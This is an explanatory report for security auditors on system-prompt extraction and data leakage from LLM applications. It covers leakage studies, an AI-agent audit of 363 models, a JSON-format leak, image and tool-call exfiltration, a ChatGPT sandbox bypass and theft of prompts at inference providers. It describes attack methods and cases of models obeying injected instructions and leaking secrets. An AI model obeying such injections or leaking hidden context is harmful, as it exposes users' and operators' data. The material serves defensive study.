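Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested applications on the market rather than prompts in a laboratory in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. The applications came from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files. According to the abstract, 92.20% of the 14,904 custom GPTs analysed were open to system prompt leakage.

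That figure needs correcting. The body of the paper gives 92.90%, which matches the counts for its nine categories, 4,318 leaks among about 4,648 custom GPTs. The researchers included only 200 from each of two very large categories, "Other" and uncategorised, so the rate excludes most of the 14,904. The sample is still large and the result is consistent, ranging from 88.5% for image generators to 95.3% for programming tools. The paper's higher figure for role-play, 96.5%, is for getting harmful content out of the model, not for leakage.

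The same extraction prompt got nothing from eight of OpenAI's own uncustomised models. Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that customising a model can weaken its protection and that careful creators can restore it. They also asked the custom GPTs that had resisted all seven of the study's attacks, and those that had resisted none, which model they ran on. All those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, though a model's account of its own version is weak evidence. Creators built these GPTs between November 2023 and January 2024.

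In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and services from ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They collected varied queries from public security communities and sent each one ten times.

Yang and colleagues couldn't see the real prompts, so they asked the developers they could reach to confirm leaks. For the other applications, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies had the same content and two researchers who read the logs separately agreed. An invented prompt would probably vary more between replies. By these criteria, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their prompts, with rates between 81.0% and 93.5% on the six platforms.

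About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction against disclosure in their system prompts. Das and colleagues found that adding such an instruction completely stopped leaks from their two GPT models, but they tried three kinds of query. Yang and colleagues drew on a public collection of queries that many people had built up by trial and error. An instruction that blocks a few known requests may do little against a large collection.

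Yang and colleagues looked for the reason inside three small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token contributes. The researchers compared the average attention on the instruction against disclosure, A_def, with the average attention on the attacker's request, A_adv:

```
defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)
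```

A ratio of 0.5 means the two receive equal attention. Yang and colleagues ran 200,000 combinations of system prompt, instruction and attack on each model. The ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded, and this difference was already present at the first token of the reply.

The model calculates attention by scoring how well each earlier token matches what it is about to write. A function called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and scales the results to add up to 1, so a token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much attention. In the successful attacks, the attacker's request scored only a little higher than the instruction, and softmax widened the gap.

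Yang and colleagues call this attention drift. They show only a correlation, and larger models may behave differently. Their defence, which pushes attention back towards the instruction, reduced leakage in the three small models, so the explanation has some support. It would also explain why disguised requests succeed, because the model's attention goes to the immediate task.

### When a close match isn't the prompt

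Even researchers who have the original prompt must decide how much of it a reply reveals. Li and colleagues show that the usual measures of this can be badly wrong. Their example is a prompt that tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. They compared it with two supposed extractions. The first copied the wording but said the agent must *refuse* to do each of these things. The second gave the correct instruction in different words and layout.

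The reversed instruction scored 59 out of 100 on BLEU, a standard measure that counts shared sequences of words, while the correct one scored 2.5. The reversed version also scored higher on BERTScore, which compares embeddings, by 96.7 to 86.5. An auditor who relied on either score might report a near-perfect extraction from the retailer when the reply had the refund rule backwards.

Li and colleagues therefore propose structural keyword matching. An LLM lists the terms in the original prompt that define its function, such as the names of tools, operations and restrictions. The score is the share of those terms that appear in the extracted text. A reply full of phrases like "you are a helpful assistant" scores close to zero, however many words it shares with the original.

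The researchers tested six attacks on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts, from role descriptions of about 100 tokens to production prompts of more than 4,000. A direct request scored higher than ExtraHerO on BLEU (11.3 versus 5.0) but recovered fewer keywords (16.5% versus 30.9%). The prompts ExtraHerO extracted were 75% similar to the originals in overall meaning. So even the best of these attacks usually recovered the gist of a prompt but less than a third of its keywords. In a preliminary test, an older attack did steadily worse as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and worse still when the user could see only the final answer.

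Agents that operate a phone, browser or desktop are harder targets because the user mostly sees their actions rather than text. Li and colleagues tested six such agents by placing queries as visible text on a web page and waiting for the agent to type its instructions into the page. The ExtraHerO attack recovered between 4% and 77% of the keywords, while most of the other attacks recovered none. One attack that recovered no keywords from the phone agent MobileAgent still scored 74% for similarity of meaning, probably because any text about operating a phone resembles a phone agent's prompt.

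Keyword matching would miss a reversed instruction that kept all the right terms, and it doesn't penalise additions. In one of the paper's examples, ExtraHerO scored 100% for extracting the prompt of a warehouse stock assistant, but the extracted version added duties in supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance. A client who read only the score would think the attacker had the exact prompt.

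### The Nevan audit

Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, avoided the problem of partial matches by hiding a secret in the system prompt that a model either prints or doesn't. The targets of their audit, Nevan, came from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through one account. After removing duplicates, they had 363 models that take in and produce text, and they froze the list on 6 October 2026. Earlier studies of this kind had covered two to ten models.

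Each model received the same short system prompt with a random code of 16 letters and digits. The prompt instructed the model never to reveal the code to anyone, whether in prose, poetry, translation, riddles or games, and not to confirm or deny guesses.

The attacker was an AI agent, OpenCode running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a human researcher steered it through a chat. The agent could reach the targets only through a program that checked every reply for the exact code, recorded a capture if the code appeared, and redacted it before the agent saw the reply. All the targets guarded the same code, so seeing it once could have contaminated the agent's later attempts.

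A captured model left the queue, and the agent moved on to the rest. The 296 captures came in four stages:

| Stage | Models captured | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared techniques | 234 | Translation into French (116), rewriting in simpler English (67), filling in a form about the conversation (21) |
| Techniques from published research | 2 | A supposed compliance audit (1), a request built up over five turns (1) |
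| Agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 | Paraphrase (22), adaptation for a foreign market (19) and translation (9), all in other languages |
| Human steering on the hardest models | 1 | A request for answers in a special format (1) |

Translation succeeded 116 times even though the system prompt explicitly forbade it. The counts don't show which method works best, because the agent tried French translation first, when all the easy targets remained. A plain request to repeat the instructions captured only three models, partly because few easy targets were left by then. The agent also captured four models released after the freeze, bringing the total to 300. Of these captures, 170 involved a language other than English.

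The researchers couldn't test 17 of the 363 models because some produced only audio, some were no longer available and some required proof of age. The headline rate of 82% counts these as models that didn't leak. The agent captured system prompts from 296 of the other 346 models, or 86%.

The other 50 models answered normally but never printed the code, and the researchers list them as pending. They include the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models in the catalogue, as well as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Somewhat older models from the same companies, such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, did print the code, as did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that powered the attacker. The newest models from the leading companies seem harder to extract from.

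"Pending" means only that one agent, with the methods it tried, hadn't succeeded by the time the researchers stopped. It doesn't show that a model is resistant. The last stage involved roughly 2,700 conversations for a single capture, but most attempts in the audit were only one message long. A more capable or more patient attacker might have done better. The pending list also includes GPT-5, although the agent captured its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the large version of Hermes 3, an open model, although the agent captured the smaller one.

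Requiring an exact match also means that a pending model could have revealed half the code, or all of it with a space between the characters, without counting as a capture. The researchers saw a partial leak from one pending model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It also reacted to fragments of the code in a way that might let an attacker use it as an oracle, a system whose responses reveal whether a guess is right. An attacker with an oracle can work out a secret piece by piece without the model ever printing it.

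According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, a capture shows that the model reproduced the code in at least one conversation, and so put a user's request above an explicit system instruction. It doesn't show how often the model would do this, because the researchers didn't repeat the attempts to measure a rate. It also doesn't show that other models in the same family would leak, or that the model would produce harmful content. The researchers make no claim about sensitive data, because the code was a meaningless string and a model might protect a credit card number more carefully.

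### Results for frontier models

Models look far more resistant to extraction in tests run by AI companies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) hid a password in the system prompt and sent prepared attacks. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 protected the password every time. On a harder version with more complex attacks, the two Claude models matched or slightly outperformed o3 and o4-mini.

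They weren't perfect on the harder test. In one case, the system prompt contained a password and a few lines of code for checking it. Opus 4 recognised the user's message as an attempt to extract the password and decided not to reveal it, but then quoted the password while explaining that the message didn't match it.

Willison, a software developer who writes about LLM security, describes a public challenge against an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant had instructions not to reveal the contents of a credentials file. People made about 6,000 attempts to obtain the contents, and none succeeded.

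The available figures for newer models cover prompt injection in general rather than extraction. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 safety documentation on 3 August 2026. The GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, at 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

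The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% measures resistance to an attacker the model was trained against, and an unfamiliar attacker could succeed more often. Still, GPT-Red outperformed human testers in a test of indirect injection, succeeding in 84% of the scenarios compared with their 13%, according to IT Brief UK.

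### Why the rates differ so much

The studies measured different things:

| Source | What it counted | Attacker's effort | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Prompts, averaged for each model | Up to 105 queries per prompt | 90% of the tokens in order | 67.9–95.2% |
| Das and colleagues | Prompts, for each model and type of query | Three types of handwritten query | Cosine similarity of at least 0.9 | 28.7–99.2% |
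| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Custom GPTs | One extraction prompt | Yes-or-no scoring of the reply | 92.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Live applications, by platform | A collection of queries, ten times each | Developer's confirmation or consistent replies | 81.0–93.5% |
| Zoppi Serpa and colleagues | Models | An adaptive agent that stopped at the first success | The exact code | 82% |
| OpenAI, password test | Attempts | Prepared attacks | Disclosure of the password | 0% for three models |
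| TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 | Attempts | Automated attacks | Any successful injection | 0.05% direct, 2.94–3.77% indirect |

The unit of measurement makes the largest difference to reported success rates. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 scored perfectly on OpenAI's password test in 2025, and both leaked the code in the Nevan audit a year later. These results are compatible because the tests counted different things. OpenAI's test ended each attempt when the model refused or leaked, and the score was the share of attempts in which the model did not leak the secret. The Nevan agent could continue after a refusal, and a single success was enough to count the model as captured.

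A low rate per attempt can turn into a high rate per target. If every indirect attack on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be:

```
1 − (1 − 0.0377)^20 ≈ 0.54
```

At 0.05% per attempt, the same calculation gives about 1%. Real attempts aren't independent, however. A model that refuses one request will often refuse similar ones, which could make the actual figure much lower, while an attacker who learns from each reply could make it higher. Still, a client who reads "3.77%" as the chance that an attacker ever succeeds would be badly misled.

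Effort has a similar effect. The gap between GPT-Red and the human testers shows that the same scenarios can produce rates of 13% and 84% with different attackers. The number of attempts doesn't fully measure effort. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 attempts in the email challenge, yet the Nevan agent captured it. The agent could talk to the model directly and adapt its approach, whereas the participants could only send emails, which the assistant had instructions to distrust.

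The results also depend on which models were tested. The custom GPTs date from the first months of the GPT Store, and Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is also several generations old. The Nevan catalogue mixes recent frontier models with small, cheap and specialised ones, such as role-play models, so its 82% is a poor guide to the risk for a company that uses one particular model. The retailer should look up its own model in the results. If the agent captured that model's prompt, the average for the other 362 doesn't matter.

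Finally, a password or random code is a different kind of secret from the retailer's refund limit. A password or code stands apart from the rest of the prompt and exists only to stay secret, so it is easy to recognise as something to protect. The refund limit is part of the assistant's work, and the assistant may reveal it in a helpful explanation of why a $180 refund needs a manager. A model that never prints a hidden code could still reveal the limit this way. No published rate measures how well a model keeps this limit secret, so a test of the retailer's assistant has to use the retailer's own prompt.

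## What other data can an LLM application give away?

The retailer's context window contains help documents, order records and earlier messages as well as the system prompt. Attackers can extract this other data with much the same techniques they use to extract the prompt, and leaking some of it would do more harm than leaking the refund limit. The data can also leave the application by routes that never appear in the chat.

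### The Quarkslab case

An assistant can keep its system prompt secret and still give away much of its other hidden context. Testers at the security company Quarkslab, where El Yadini works, attacked a client's customer-support assistant before its launch. They made more than 200 attempts and never obtained the system prompt, but they did obtain much of the other hidden context, including procedures written for support staff.

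In each of the first 129 attempts, the testers tried to get the assistant to disclose something about itself. They asked outright, hid the question inside a legitimate one, scrambled the wording and gave the assistant a role to play. They also imitated the debugging messages that developers see, planted fake tool results, and tried to slip in a display preference or a rule for the footer of each reply. The assistant refused most of these requests, and the others produced no leak.

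Attempt 130 was the first to specify an answer format without asking for information about the assistant. It failed, as the earlier attempts had, but attempt 131, another format request, produced the first leak.

The format was raw JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange labelled data. To protect the client, El Yadini demonstrates the attack on a replica, the assistant of an invented health insurer called MediFail Health. A router in the replica directs each question to one of five agents, which have four tools and a store of four internal procedures between them. The assistant normally answers a member's question about an insurance claim in prose, but when the member also requests raw JSON, it returns the tool's unedited output.

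The replica's only protection against this was an instruction in the system prompt, and nothing checked the model's answer before the server passed it on. Asking about one's own claim is legitimate, so the model had no reason to refuse, and the request for JSON looked like a formatting preference.

The testers then obtained, in stages, the router and its list of agents, the agents' configuration, the classifier's output, the tool calls with their arguments, and finally the internal documents. By then a small script was enough to harvest the document store one subject at a time. The testers also knew that the client's software used LangChain, because its replies carried a prefix that LangChain puts on its run identifiers.

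A model can invent plausible JSON as easily as a plausible system prompt. The testers replayed promising requests in fresh sessions until they could reproduce the results reliably, which makes invention unlikely. It is less clear how often the requests worked. The testers never learned which model the client used, and El Yadini cautions that the replica, which runs on GPT-4.1 mini, shows the mechanism but not the success rates.

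An auditor assigned to test only the system prompt would have reported that the assistant resisted extraction. That report would have been true, and 129 varied attempts without a leak would have looked like strong evidence. Even an auditor who thought to try different output formats might have stopped after attempt 130. The client could then have launched an assistant that disclosed its staff procedures to anyone who asked for JSON.

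### What can leak, and who is harmed

At the retailer, a customer who asks for a reply in JSON might get the complete order record instead of a short update about a lamp. This is a data breach if the order belongs to a stranger, but customers learn little new if the order is their own. An auditor therefore needs to know where the leaked text came from as well as how the model came to output it.

| Source | Example at the retailer | Who is harmed | Layer that failed |
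|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents and their metadata | A staff guide to spotting refund fraud, with its file name and author | The retailer and anyone the document names | Document search that ignores who may read what |
| Tool schemas and call arguments | The name of the lookup function and the order number sent to it | Mainly the retailer | Server that passes on raw output |
| Tool results | A stranger's delivery address | The stranger | Permission check on the order database |
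| Memory and other users' conversations | A saved note that a customer is moving house | That customer | Separation between accounts |
| Memorised training data | A phone number from an old support ticket | The owner of the number | Selection and cleaning of the training data |

The model outputs the text in every row, but it could disclose the stranger's address only because the server had fetched it. Making the model better at refusing would not fix the server's mistake.

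Retrieved documents leak easily because the search doesn't account for who is asking unless the developer adds a check. If a colleague puts the fraud guide in the same store as the help pages, a customer's question about damaged goods can bring the guide into the context window. Metadata can also leak sensitive information, even when the passage itself is harmless. A file name may reveal an unannounced product, and an author field gives the attacker the name of an employee to impersonate.

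Leaked tool schemas and call arguments usually do little harm by themselves, but they help an attacker plan the next step. Suppose a leaked call shows that the retailer's model supplies a customer number along with the order number. The attacker now knows that the server may be using that customer number, rather than the login session, to determine whose orders to look up. The attacker would probably then try giving the assistant another customer's number.

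That works if the assistant can read every order and doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see the one requested, a flaw known as a confused deputy. Tool results are therefore the source most likely to harm people who have never used the chatbot. An auditor can at least report the missing permission check as a conventional finding.

Some assistants save notes from one conversation and add them to later ones so that customers don't have to repeat themselves. This feature, usually called memory, keeps what customers said long after they close the chat. If the software files a note under the wrong account, the assistant may tell one customer another's new address, even if nobody has attacked it. An auditor who uses a single test account can't discover this because every note the assistant recalls will belong to that account.

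Training data can contain secrets. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The search found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. One credential gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. The search did not cover models trained on the datasets, so the figures show what a model could have memorised, not what an attacker could extract from it. An application audit should test for training-data extraction if the client has trained or fine-tuned a model on private data. If the client only sends requests to another company's model, that company is responsible for the test, and the auditor should record training data as out of scope so that nobody mistakes the omission for a pass.

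### The routes out

Text from the context window can leave an application by at least five routes:

| Route | How the data leaves | Who receives it | Where an auditor could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reply | The model includes it in an answer | The user | The chat window |
| Links and images | The model puts it in a web address that the user's software opens | The owner of the address | The browser's network traffic |
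| Tool calls | The model puts it in an argument, such as the text of an email | Whoever the tool contacts | The server's record of calls |
| Logs | Software saves the request or the reply | Anyone who can read the logs | The places where the logs are stored |
| Model provider | The server sends the whole request to be processed | The provider, its suppliers and any intruder | Usually nowhere within the client's reach |

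An auditor who types messages into the chat window and reads the replies is watching only the first of these routes.

The auditor would miss data leaked through images, for example. Suppose the retailer's second assistant, which summarises complaints for staff, reads a complaint containing hidden instructions. The model follows them and adds an image to its summary. The image's address points to the attacker's server and includes a customer's name and phone number. As soon as the summary appears, the employee's browser requests the image, and the attacker's server records the address, including the customer's details. The employee may notice only a missing picture.

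An automated test could easily overlook this. Many testing programs send messages straight to the server and save the replies as text, so no browser loads the image. The saved reply would contain an odd-looking address, but a search for the system prompt's wording wouldn't flag it. The user is also the victim here, whereas most extraction tests assume the user is the attacker. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that an attack on the assistant Grok sent users' personal data to an attacker's web address, and mentions a similar case in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

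A tool call can send data out even when the reply looks harmless. If the retailer gave its assistant a tool for sending confirmation emails, instructions in a hostile document could make the assistant email an order history to an outsider and then tell the customer that nothing is wrong. Similarly, when Pedro and colleagues attacked the job-listings chatbot, its reply did not mention a database change.

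Logs often hold data the user never saw. A developer who saves complete requests for debugging also saves the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the order records, and may keep them for years. Anyone with access to the logs can read them without sending the assistant a message.

Developers may not know what their logs contain. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the leading providers hide it by returning it to the developer's software in encrypted blocks. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study whose researchers found a way to decode these blocks. They collected 315,320 blocks from session logs that developers had shared publicly, and recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. That is only about one credential per 1,700 blocks, but an attacker who can decode them in bulk doesn't need a high rate. The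 developers who shared the logs had good reason to think nobody could read the encrypted blocks.

### An exit through ChatGPT's page preview

OpenAI introduced an optional setting called Lockdown Mode in June 2026 to make it harder for prompt injections to send data out of ChatGPT. It limits the network requests that the application can make. The security company Check Point found a way around it, which The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes. The flaw was in a feature that shows a live preview of web pages inside the chat. An attack would have gone roughly like this:

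1. The attacker prepares a hostile prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat, and the victim opens it.
2. The conversation produces a web page, which ChatGPT displays as a preview. The model can presumably copy text from the victim's conversation into the page as it writes it.
3. ChatGPT runs the page in a sandbox, an enclosed area where the page can't read the application's cookies and can't contact outside servers without the user's consent.
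4. The page contains a second page nested inside it. ChatGPT intercepts the outer page's direct attempts to open a new window, but the nested page still has a working way to open one.
5. The new window opens outside the sandbox. The restrictions no longer apply to it, so it can send the data to the attacker's server.

In the desktop version of ChatGPT, this could happen without the victim clicking anything. The attacker also controlled what the new window displayed and could have shown a fake ChatGPT update that installed malware.

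An extraction test would probably have missed the attack, because it appears in the conversation as a block of web page code. The sandbox failed because OpenAI had blocked the usual way of opening a window but left the underlying permission in place. OpenAI fixed this without changing the model on 18 September 2026, about seven weeks before the story appeared. The model may still follow hostile instructions in a shared chat, but it can no longer leak data by this route.

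A week before Check Point's disclosure, a company called Parameter Labs had described a different flaw in the same preview feature. An attacker could publish a malicious conversation through ChatGPT's normal sharing function and send someone the link. If the recipient clicked on the preview once, the attacker's code ran with access to the recipient's logged-in account. An auditor of any chatbot that displays web pages, images or other active content has good reason to examine the display software as carefully as the model.

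### Two million canaries

Data can also leak after the retailer's server sends its request, with no attack on the model or the application. The request goes to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others, often through several intermediaries. The industrial security company Dragos investigated what happens to prompts along the way. Its chief research officer is HD Moore, who created the penetration-testing tool Metasploit. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts and disregard for customers' privacy settings.

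Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Each prompt contained canaries, unique made-up secrets whose appearance elsewhere proves a leak. Some were web links that existed nowhere else, and others were login details, including keys to empty accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The researchers then waited for someone to open a link or try a key.

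Attackers had been stealing data from three providers, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that in the largest breach, the attacker copied every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October and obtained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key only once, to a single provider, so it could tell where each had leaked.

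The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. Even a model that refused every extraction attempt would not have prevented the theft.

The attacker tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add new users to keep access. The same attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers, since secrets from both turned up on one rented server. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests, which went through the same systems as the bait.

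Other data leaked without a break-in, through resellers that received customers' prompts. One inference marketplace sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and resellers can choose to log and keep whatever their customers send. The resellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals with home internet connections. One of them, working from a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

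A customer might not know that a reseller was involved. One of the keys the person in France tried had gone through a separate routing service, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The service has since told Dragos that it stopped forwarding this traffic. When the researchers traced about 2,000 routes, they found several hundred systems they couldn't identify. They also found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so some customers' models were receiving instructions or other text the customers hadn't written.

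The web links are harder to interpret than the keys, because software may open a link automatically, while nobody logs in with a stolen key by accident. Dragos found that the systems of a Chinese AI lab, which it doesn't name, opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, including some prompts sent to American companies that host the models.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) gives one possible explanation. It summarises a notice from the model developer MiniMax, which admitted that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, stored them and visited some of them. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed, and found no sign that prompts had otherwise reached third parties. This would be much less sinister than theft, but a private link can itself be a secret, and the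 customers hadn't agreed to the visits.

In another case, people were clearly involved. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a link, someone posted that link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. The Hacker News reports that Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have read a stored copy of the full prompt.

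Many of the affected requests were flagged for Zero Data Retention, a setting that means the provider doesn't routinely store prompts or replies after processing them. Attackers still stole some of the flagged requests. The Chinese lab's systems opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked for no data collection or no retention. Even a provider that honours the setting has to process the prompt to answer it, and an intruder can copy it then.

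OpenRouter, the service through which the Nevan researchers reached their targets, responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The company said it had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. It withdrew the status from some endpoints as a precaution, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It hasn't named the three providers it removed, so they may not be the three that attackers broke into.

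The study can't show how common such thefts are. A canary exposes only a thief who uses it, and someone who copies prompts to read them or to train a model on them may never use the planted key, so the count of three is a minimum.

### Other leaks from suppliers

Several companies disclosed their own incidents in the same month. The inference provider Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for the repository along with some code. An intruder used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

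An attacker took control of a NEAR AI server by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the attacker could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also retrieved chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. Two customers' access keys were also in logs.

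People can suffer from a breach at a company they have never heard of. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an incident at the provider Fireworks AI that exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, an application for notes and documents. Notion, rather than its users, had chosen Fireworks AI as a supplier.

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that companies commonly install between their applications and their model providers. Handling many applications' requests in one place is convenient, but it also makes the gateway a good place to steal them. Unlike a provider's servers, the gateway belongs to the client, so an auditor can ask to include it in the test.

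A thief who copies traffic from a provider will be more interested in credentials and customer records than in the retailer's refund limit. Every request would include the password that a developer pasted into the tool description, so every company that handles the requests would receive it, even if no customer ever extracted it through the chat. If the model needs an order record to answer a question, the retailer has to send that too, but it can first remove the fields the model doesn't need, such as the delivery address.

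## When is a leaked prompt a vulnerability, and how severe is it?

A retailer's system prompt could contain both a database password and a refund limit, and an attacker could extract them with the same request. The password could expose every customer's data, while the refund limit is useful only for making dishonest claims. Security organisations and software companies disagree about whether the extraction is itself a vulnerability, and an auditor has to decide this before rating its severity.

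### Is the leak itself the flaw?

In its 2025 entry, OWASP took the view that a leaked prompt is not a vulnerability. OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Suppose a prompt explains that administrators may edit customer records, and the model decides from the conversation who is an administrator. In OWASP's view, the flaw is that the application leaves this decision to the model, and stopping the leak would not fix it. If the prompt contains a password, the flaw is that someone stored it there.

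This explains the cause well but is less helpful for judging severity. Storing a password in a prompt is a mistake, but it harms nobody until somebody reads the password, so the leak makes a break-in possible. OWASP's 2026 edition gives more weight to exposure, which, according to Invicti, it presents as an amplifier of other risks. For example, leaked rules help an attacker aim a prompt injection, and leaked tool schemas reveal functions to misuse.

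Some developers have made their prompts public. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI put the prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Extracting a published prompt discloses nothing new, but the published prompt may be only part of the hidden context. Willison pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic's published prompts for Claude 4 left out the tool descriptions. Both companies wrote these prompts for general-purpose chatbots, so their example is weak evidence that the retailer could safely publish a prompt containing its refund limit.

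### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

Other companies regard their prompts as confidential business assets. OpenEvidence, which offers an LLM to medical professionals, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in US federal court in February 2025. It alleged that a Pathway founder had repeatedly tried to make the model reveal its full prompt, sometimes by adding the request to an ordinary question about a drug. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get access. The suit included claims of computer fraud and breach of contract, but lawyers were most interested in the claim that Pathway had misappropriated a trade secret.

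US federal law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Proper means include reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it. In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss OpenEvidence's lawsuit. According to JD Supra, it argued that prompt injection through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, and that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any non-public information. In a brief supporting dismissal, Pathway Medical (2025) also argued that OpenEvidence had failed to identify a trade secret.

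Gershenson and Pope (2026) explain in the legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* why the case was hard to fit into existing law. If every user with a login can get the text by asking for it, the text looks easy to find out. Companies in such cases have responded by comparing prompts to source code, which a software company can protect even while selling the compiled program to the public. The comparison is weaker for prompts that are easy to extract. Recovering source code from a compiled program usually takes skill and time, but some models have printed their instructions in reply to a single plain request.

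The Pathway case ended before the court settled the question. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit on 23 October 2025, after the medical technology company Doximity had bought Pathway. The withdrawal was "without prejudice", so OpenEvidence could sue again, and it planned to pursue the allegations in a separate suit against Doximity.

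OpenEvidence had filed the Doximity suit in June 2025, along with a third suit against Veracity Health. It settled with Veracity Health at the end of October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025), so only the Doximity suit remained. Doximity had asked a judge in September to dismiss it, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). The Doximity suit raises the same problem. In a column on the suit, the law firm Troutman (2025) asks whether details that a model freely provides can still be a trade secret.

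OpenEvidence's position is compatible with OWASP's advice. A company can try to keep its prompt from competitors and still design the application so that a leak wouldn't compromise its security. A competitor who copies a good medical prompt may save months of work without seeing any patient data. If an audit client says its prompt is valuable, that is relevant to the business impact of a leak, but it doesn't make the application less secure.

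### What bug bounty programmes pay for

The large AI companies have had to decide whether prompt leaks count as vulnerabilities because they run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Microsoft (2023) originally listed the system prompt, along with training data and model weights, among the data whose confidentiality determined a vulnerability's severity. Under Microsoft's current classification for AI systems, extracting a service's system prompt now "is not considered to be a vulnerability", whether the attacker does it through the service or in some other way.

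The same classification treats the extraction of other users' inputs as a vulnerability, rated Important if the inputs are confidential and Low if they aren't. The highest rating, Critical, applies to a prompt injection that takes another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user having to click anything. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between $250 and $30,000 for qualifying reports, but its list of submissions that typically earn nothing includes attacks that aim to leak the system prompt, disclosure of server names, and most stack traces. Microsoft evidently regards the prompt as a similarly minor technical detail.

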